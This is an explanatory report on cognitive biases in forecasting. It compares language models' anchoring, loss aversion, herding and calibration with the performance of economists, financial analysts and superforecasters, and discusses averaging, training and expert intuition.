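Running one model ten times is not equivalent to testing ten people, because more runs only give a more precise average for that model on that problem. They don't show whether the result holds for other problems or models. Kraishan therefore treated the problems, not the runs, as independent evidence, which left only five observations for each bias.

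The models' training data also include the classic experiments. A model might solve the taxi problem by reproducing the published solution, or show a bias because so many papers describe people showing it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three meta-analyses that put lambda, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed when they chose among gambles. The instructions told the models to use only the information provided, which encourages them to copy the reported result, so the experiment can't show how much the classic papers affect a model's ordinary answers.

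Results can also depend on how a problem is written. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that even a small model, Qwen3-8B, made almost no errors on problems like the taxi one when the numbers were clearly set out. Its answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points on four similar problems that presented the numbers in a story.

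### Can a model be loss averse?

A model has no money to lose, so it is unclear what loss aversion would mean for it. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel. Eight rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. But when two of the models rated many sums in a single prompt, the difference disappeared for one and reversed for the other. Marks and Vollberg don't regard these ratings as evidence that the models feel anything.

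Choices are easier to interpret. When the same nine models chose between gambles and guaranteed sums, their lambdas ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, mostly below the human averages. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a lambda of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that work through a problem before answering.

A lambda of 1, which means weighing gains and losses equally, is not necessarily the right benchmark for an adviser. A model that does this may give poor advice to a client who hates losing money, even if its calculations are perfect.

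### Forecasting stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their likely return the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had entered on a forecasting website.

Both the people and GPT-4o favoured stocks that had recently risen. The latest week had about three times as much influence on people's rankings as the week before it, and more than ten times as much on GPT-4o's. Stocks that had recently risen actually tended to do slightly worse the next week, so GPT-4o's rankings were worse than random. The pattern was the same for returns after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memorised prices are unlikely to explain it.

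Other models behaved similarly. When Chen and colleagues asked for forecasts of the whole American market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's. These results support the suggestion that ChatGPT misled the executives in the Nvidia experiment by extrapolating from the past rise.

GPT-4o was also too optimistic on average. In 500 cases, Chen and colleagues gave it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return, with an 80% interval. The average forecast was a gain of 2.0%, compared with an actual average of 1.12%. The intervals contained the actual return about 69% of the time, whereas using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have achieved 78%. Most of the misses, however, were returns above the interval, so GPT-4o underestimated how often a stock would do extremely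 well.

The intervals may be only slightly too narrow. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 cases and found a hit rate of 76.9%, against 79.0% for the historical percentiles. Either result is far better than the finance chiefs' 36%, but the finance chiefs were predicting the market a year ahead and had no table of past returns in front of them.

Better prompts helped only a little. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, to use a statistical model, or to avoid known biases. The most successful prompt, which had the model reflect on a well-known paper about extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions, reduced extrapolation by about 30%. According to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a Markus' Academy summary of a talk by Green, a real solution probably requires further training of the models. Chen and colleagues did not test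 any models released in 2026, so these findings may not apply to them.

### Anchoring and framing in newer models

Jhang tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To test for anchoring, Jhang paired each factual question with a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and described it in the prompt as the output of a random number generator. Jhang measured anchoring with a version of the anchoring index based on ratios instead of differences.

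The random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, meaning its estimates were about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the index was 0.95, and its estimates more than doubled. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, to an index of 0.34, but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, to 0.20.

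The newest models may have done well because they already had the answers. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the true figure so often that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Confidence may also matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Owusu and Feldman in which anchors had little effect on a model's high-confidence answers, even wrong ones, but did shift correct answers given with low confidence.

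Kraishan's management problems had no answers to memorise, which makes them more like a judge's sentencing decision, and there anchoring appeared in all seven models. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Bias | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
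| Continuing a failing course of action | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Relying on what comes easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically significant on a stricter test that accounts for having just five problems per bias. The negative score for framing means that the wording shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction to people's. The models' answers are still inconsistent, since the wording should make no difference. The negative score for loss aversion may not be an error, because a model that simply chose the higher average payoff would also score negative.

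Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models were no less biased. However, GPT-5.1 produced only about 117 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 600 at most, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect. Telling the models to restate every number in the problem reduced anchoring by about a tenth, though this could be due to chance.

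Earlier studies conflict on whether better models are less prone to anchoring. According to Jhang, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. General warnings about bias do not reliably reduce it. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised accuracy on framing problems from 18% to 24% but lowered it from 82% to 63% on problems about the disposition effect (selling winning shares too early).

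### Herding among copies of a model

AI systems increasingly use each other's output, which could lead to herding. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each of 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played thousands of listeners with different ages, backgrounds and tastes. In turn, each listener picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

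In some groups, listeners could see how many recommendations each song already had. In others, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. A third kind of group saw no recommendations, which showed what the model would choose independently. Those choices are the benchmark because this task, unlike the urn experiments, has no correct answer.

Every model changed its recommendations when shown the counts. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the models' independent choices was about nine times as high as it had been for people in Music Lab, or four times as high when popular songs came first. These ratios exaggerate the difference because the divergence grows faster than the shift in recommendations. For example, if two songs would each get half the recommendations without influence, a 60–40 split scores 0.02 and an 80–20 split scores 0.19, so a shift three times as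 large scores almost ten times as high.

People's choices also moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, while the models' choices did not do so consistently. The comparison is rough because people listened to and downloaded real songs, while the models only read lyrics.

More capable models herded less. Models without reasoning moved two to three times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Each group contained only one model, and groups that mix models might behave differently.

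### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about science, logic, reading and other subjects. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time.

In one test, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. Life tables gave the true probability. The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year, with an average confidence of 34% when the true probability was 10%. They were underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, with an average confidence of 80% when the true probability was 92%. People's estimates of their own quiz scores followed the same pattern, possibly for a similar reason.

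The five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average probability of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other six. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are still poorly calibrated on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that none of the models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, was well calibrated overall on logical proofs.

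Forecasts of real events give mixed results. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities models gave for football results were not consistently too high or too low. The result a model rated most likely occurred 73% of the time when its confidence was highest and 50% of the time when it was lowest. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration, and none beat the betting market.

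Newer models are not always better forecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. The models could not look anything up, and would probably have done better with a search tool. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so a poor score doesn't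 necessarily mean overconfidence.

### When many people consult the same model

Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If N forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore worth only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent forecasters.

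Combining forecasts from different AI models may not reduce error much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

In the earlier example, the average forecast of 25 analysts had a typical error of 2 points before they consulted an AI system and 2.7 points afterwards. If the analysts had split equally among three equally accurate systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.77, the typical error would still have been 2.5 points. If the three systems' errors had been uncorrelated, it would have been 1.8 points, lower than without AI.

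A high correlation doesn't prove that models share a bias. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because both are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Jo (2026) similarly argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to agree too much unless researchers allow for difficulty. Spiro compares models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the human figures come from other research that used different questions.

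Spiro's study provides more direct evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that the events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the error.

Spiro also looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear effect of the models. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because their own forecasts were much more accurate. People with less forecasting experience might rely on a model more.

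## What do the biases mean for forecasts and for trust in experts?

The Brier score is the usual way to measure how much a bias damages someone's forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

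Because the score squares the errors, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if they say 60%, and a worse score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 if they say 90%.

Overconfidence also worsens the score. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time. The average score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for every event. With the same knowledge, forecasting 70% would have lowered the average to 0.21.

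### Averaging forecasts

The easiest way to improve a forecast is to average it with other people's. Suppose 25 economists share a bias of 5 points, and each also makes an independent error of typically 10 points. The mean squared error is 5² + 10² = 125 for one economist and 5² + 10²/25 = 29 for the average of all 25. Averaging shrinks the independent errors but not the shared bias, so the mean squared error stays above 5² = 25 however many economists are included.

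Herding reduces the benefit of averaging because it makes errors less independent. Suppose ten unbiased forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points. If they work separately, their average has a typical error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points. Now suppose one of them publishes first and the other nine move halfway towards that forecast. The typical errors become:

- for each of the nine followers: √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points
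- for the average of all ten: √(5.5² + 9 × 0.5²) = 5.7 points

Each follower's forecast has become more accurate, but the average forecast has become much less accurate. The forecasts are also closer together, so a client who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust them more.

Averaging probabilities can also produce forecasts that are too close to 50%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, analysed forecasts of world events that Good Judgment Project volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. Among people who worked alone without training, averaging improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise but worsened it by 0.02 in other ways, for a net gain of about 0.05. One cause of the loss is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. An error can pull a forecast of 95% down a long way but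 push it up by only five points, which moves the average towards 50%. Taking the median reduced this problem, and converting the probabilities to an unlimited scale before averaging almost removed it.

Averaging forecasts can also lose information. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone investigates, and two forecasters with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 70%. The odds from each piece of evidence are 7 to 3, so together they are 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both forecasters had based their forecasts on the same newspaper article, 70% would be right. The best way to combine forecasts depends on whether people disagree because they make random errors or because they know different things.

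Crowds forecast fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A bigger crowd is not always better. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting systems and professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems roughly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 fell well behind.

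### How economists respond to news

A forecaster who uses information well should make errors that nobody could have predicted from that information. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, applied this test to American inflation forecasts made between 1970 and 2020 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They estimated

outcome − new forecast = constant + β × (new forecast − old forecast).

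If economists revise their forecasts by the right amount, β is zero. For individual economists, β was −0.2, which means that when an economist raised a forecast by one percentage point, inflation turned out about 0.2 points below the new forecast on average. A rise of 0.8 points would have been better. But for the average of all the economists' forecasts, β was 1.1, so when the average rose by one point, inflation turned out 1.1 points above the new average. The average should have moved about twice as far.

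Individual forecasters can revise too much while their average forecast moves too little, because each has only part of the information. Suppose economists expect inflation of 2%, with a variance of 1, and each also has a private signal whose error has a variance of 3. The correct weight on the signal is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. Overconfident economists think the error variance is only 1, so they use a weight of a half. If inflation rises to 4%, the signals will average 4% and the economists' average forecast will be 3%. An economist whose own signal was 4% should forecast 2.5%, so a forecast of 3% is an over-reaction. But someone who could see all the signals would forecast 4%, so the average has moved too little.

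Individual over-revision could also have other causes. An economist may exaggerate to stand out, and random errors in the reported figures would have the same effect, since a forecast that is too high by accident looks like an excessive upward revision. Broer and Kohlhas prefer overconfidence as the explanation because economists gave too much weight to the survey's previous average forecast and to recent inflation, but too little to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate. Neither exaggeration nor random errors would easily produce this mixture.

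Broer and Kohlhas attribute the heavy weight on the previous average, which looks like herding, to economists underrating their colleagues' information. These economists expect the average to move only a little when conditions change, so when it moves a lot, they conclude that something dramatic has happened.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the survey form to find out what the economists knew. The form shows the latest official figures beside the spaces for the answers, so every economist sees them. The gap between a new figure and an economist's earlier forecast of it measures how much the figure surprised that economist. The researchers could then divide each forecast revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the economist's previous forecast, and a remainder.

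Economists stayed too close to their previous forecasts for every variable and at every horizon. They usually under-reacted to public news and, in most cases, over-reacted to the rest, which Adam and colleagues treat as private information. Adam and colleagues estimate that economists underestimate the typical error in this private information by a factor of 2 to 5. This overprecision also explains why economists stayed too close to their previous forecasts, which they had based partly on earlier private information that they trusted too much.

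The remainder may not be entirely private, though, because it includes anything that is neither on the form nor in the old forecast, such as a central banker's speech that every economist heard. Forecasters who over-reacted to such a speech would also be making a mistake, but they would not necessarily be overrating their own information.

A user of these surveys could discount one economist's sudden change of mind and expect the average forecast to keep moving in its latest direction. The size of the adjustment is uncertain. After 1992, β was −0.38 for individuals and 0.57 for the average, and over the whole period individual revisions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in errors.

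### Certified analysts and students

The survey has no comparison group for its economists. In *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022) compared certified Japanese financial analysts with students at Osaka University, which is highly selective, in four forecasting experiments. The first had 212 analysts and 228 students, and the last had 153 analysts and 155 students. The analysts had more than ten years' experience on average. The two groups scored about equally on a test of cognitive reflection. The researchers paid analysts five times as much as students to reflect their higher wages.

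| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Price the next up or down movement of a random series | No clear difference |
| Forecast an unnamed share from 12 monthly figures | Analysts more accurate, but only when they had to convert prices into returns or the reverse |
| Forecast an unnamed share from a year of daily prices | Students more accurate |
| Forecast the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, three to four weeks ahead | Analysts more accurate |

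After correction for the number of comparisons, each of the three differences has a p-value of about 0.08, so each could be due to chance.

The Nikkei task was closest to the analysts' real work. Participants knew which index they were forecasting, could use any source, and repeated the task in up to six rounds during 2021. Analysts missed by 5.1% on average and students by 7.1%. Financial knowledge, measured by a short quiz, accounted for about 62% of the analysts' advantage. Years of experience did not explain their performance.

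Both groups' forecasts were less accurate than simply repeating the latest value of the index, which requires no expertise and would have missed by only 2.1%. The prize probably widened this gap, because only the most accurate analyst and the most accurate student in each round won anything. That gave participants a reason to guess boldly, since many rivals may choose a number near today's price. Even so, an investor would have done better with the latest closing price than with a typical analyst's forecast.

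### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political experts and published the results in 2005. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules and hardly better than well-informed non-specialists. Roughly 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

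Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The agency asked hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and could update them at any time. The project randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to online teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them together in teams.

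Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided the resulting improvements into three parts. To see what the parts mean, suppose a researcher tosses two fair coins and forecasters estimate the chance that both land heads. Forecasters who know nothing else should answer 25%.

- Information: a forecaster who sees the first coin says 50% if it is heads and 0% if it is tails. These forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
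- Bias: a forecaster who wrongly believes that each coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high on average.
- Noise: a forecaster who sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

The table shows Brier scores 30 days before each question closed, and the model's estimate of how much each part reduced the comparison group's score.

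| Change | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounted for the largest part of every improvement. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise from the comparison groups' forecasts would have roughly halved their Brier scores, while removing all bias would have cut them by about a quarter.

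These results seem to support Kahneman's suspicion that noise does more damage than bias. However, bias in this model means only a tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change. Most groups overestimated it, since only about one question in five ended in a change. Overconfidence counts as noise, because an overconfident person's forecasts are too close to 0% or 100%. The tutorial included a warning about overconfidence, so part of its effect on "noise" may have been a reduction in what most psychologists would call a bias.

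The project randomly assigned people to training and teams, so these probably caused the improvements. It chose superforecasters for one year's results, and they also worked with other excellent forecasters, so their lead combines personal skill with the benefit of good colleagues. Their lead wasn't just luck, because they remained more accurate the next year.

About ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary teams, putting the chance of change too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were trying to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and get a slightly better score 95% of the time. The expected score is worse (0.0495 instead of 0.0475), but the gamble may be worth it to someone who cares only about coming first. Forecasters who compete for clients or attention may face the same temptation.

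### Predictions of AI progress

Many of the project's questions concerned gradual political and economic change. AI has moved much faster, so it is a hard test for people who rely on past trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

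Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about tests of language models, and the fourth was about the first gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI system achieved this in July 2025. On average across the four questions, superforecasters had given what happened a probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given it 24.6%. For the Olympiad, they had given 2.3% and 8.6%. Those two forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible.

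Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would probably get all four questions about the same technology wrong, so the questions are not independent tests. The specialists' better result on AI also may not reflect better knowledge, because they expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made their climate forecasts less accurate. They expected "green" hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the specialists' overestimate was larger.

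Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The crowd's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe.

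The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May 2026, the median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to be able to outperform a professional who is better than about 90% of colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median specialist expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Specialists' uncertainty was wide, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065.

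A shorter-term forecast can already be partly checked. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These medians were probably too low, because the best result can only stay the same or rise and more than seven months of the year remained.

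Specialists and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the previous summer, and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much as specialists. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, so one upward revision is not a sign of bias. But if the panel's average keeps rising from one survey to the next, each revision was probably too small, as with the economists' average forecast of inflation.

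### When is an expert's intuition trustworthy?

Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the quick judgements of experienced fire commanders, tried to settle their differences in a joint paper in 2009. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those links, with prompt and clear feedback.

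How well the conditions hold varies between professions, and often between two tasks in the same job.

| Judgement | Regular environment? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain | Fairly | Yes, the next day |
| The cause of an emergency patient's symptoms | Fairly | Often not, because the patient moves on |
| The value of a house | Fairly | After the sale, though the asking price may have influenced it |
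| The right prison sentence | No agreed right answer | No |
| Next month's share prices | Barely | Yes, but luck largely determines the result |
| Distant political events | Barely | Years later, if ever |

Kahneman and Klein warned that people can feel equally sure of an intuition whether or not they have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Much of the evidence fits this warning. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, while chief financial officers predicting the stock market are not. Judges with long experience were as easily anchored as junior lawyers, and more certain of their sentences.

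Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician had infected them by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients.

The conditions are less useful for predicting how good a particular group will be. There is no agreed measure of regularity, and people can easily label an environment irregular because its experts have failed. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have had feedback every quarter for decades and still over-react to their own information. World politics looks like a poor place to learn, yet superforecasters became good at forecasting the answers to questions that closed within six months. Bao and colleagues note that Tetlock and Kahneman, once sceptical of such skill, came to accept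 that superforecasters consistently beat their peers.

### Can training reduce the biases?

The Good Judgment Project provides some of the best evidence on training because it measured accuracy on real events over months, whereas most trials use test questions soon after a lesson. In a tutorial that took about an hour, forecasters learned to ask how often similar events had happened, to average predictions from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. In 2016 Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of four years. That is a large improvement for an hour of training, although the effect on any one forecast is small.

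Some laboratory effects are larger. In 2015 Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and a video that taught people about several biases, including anchoring in one of the two experiments. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. The game gave people practice and feedback on how biased their own answers were, which may explain its stronger effect. But the tests resembled the lessons, so people who learned to spot a bias in the tests may not spot it in their jobs.

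"Considering the opposite" is a way to correct a single judgement rather than change a person's habits. In an experiment published in 2000, Mussweiler and colleagues took a used car to German mechanics and dealers and suggested a high or low value for it. Some of the experts had to think of reasons why the suggested value might be wrong before giving their own estimates. This reduced the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates by about two thirds. A judge could do the same with a prosecutor's demand. The effect doesn't need to last, because people can repeat the procedure for each case, but they have to remember to use it.

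Changing the question can help with overprecision. One way is to ask for probabilities across a full set of bins, as in the economists' survey. Another is to ask for forecasts for several earlier dates first, which Jain and colleagues found in 2013 led people to give wider intervals for a distant date. The width of the intervals should match the errors that people actually make, since someone can reach any hit rate by making intervals wide enough.

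An organisation that has kept its old forecasts can use the errors in them to set a range around a new one, without asking anyone to feel less certain. If a company's sales forecasts have missed by more than 15% in one year out of five, 15% either side of the new forecast is a reasonable 80% interval. The method fails when the future is unlike the past, but it does take past surprises into account.

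Similar changes in procedure reduce the damage from herding and noise. A committee can collect written estimates before anyone speaks, then average them. Discussion afterwards may still help, since teams beat individuals in the tournament. But the project had warned its teams about groupthink and told them to challenge one another, so ordinary office meetings may not bring the same benefit.

### Does a bias score predict accuracy at work?

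There is little direct evidence that employers could avoid all this by hiring people who score well on tests of bias. The closest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who measured cognitive reflection rather than a particular bias. Higher scores were associated with better performance on the random series but did not predict accuracy in forecasting the Nikkei, the task most like an analyst's job.

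Ability probably matters more in groups where it varies more. Students from a less selective university scored lower than the Osaka students on cognitive reflection and did worse on two of the three laboratory tasks. Superforecasters also do better than most people on tests of reasoning. If all of a bank's applicants have passed hard exams, the exams have already removed much of this difference.

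Unreliable measurement makes prediction harder still. Suppose resistance to bias has a true correlation of 0.4 with accuracy at work, the bias test has a reliability of 0.5, and the record of accuracy has a reliability of 0.4. The attenuation formula then gives an observed correlation of 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.18. If the bank picked two applicants at random, the one with the better test score would have the better record only about 56% of the time.

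Skill at forecasting may not carry over from one task to another. In the Japanese experiments, the average correlation between people's errors in different tasks was 0.01. The correlation is low partly because of noise, since a few forecasts of share prices are a poor measure of anyone's skill. But it is still a reason to doubt that any short test would identify the analysts who are best at every task.

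A record of past forecasts on similar questions is a better guide, as the superforecasters' results show, but building one can take a long time. Suppose two forecasters' expected Brier scores differ by 0.05, roughly the gap between trained individuals and trained teams. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. An employer would then need about 125 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting which forecaster is better. A weather forecaster answers that many in a few months, but a finance chief who predicts the stock market once a year would need more than a century.
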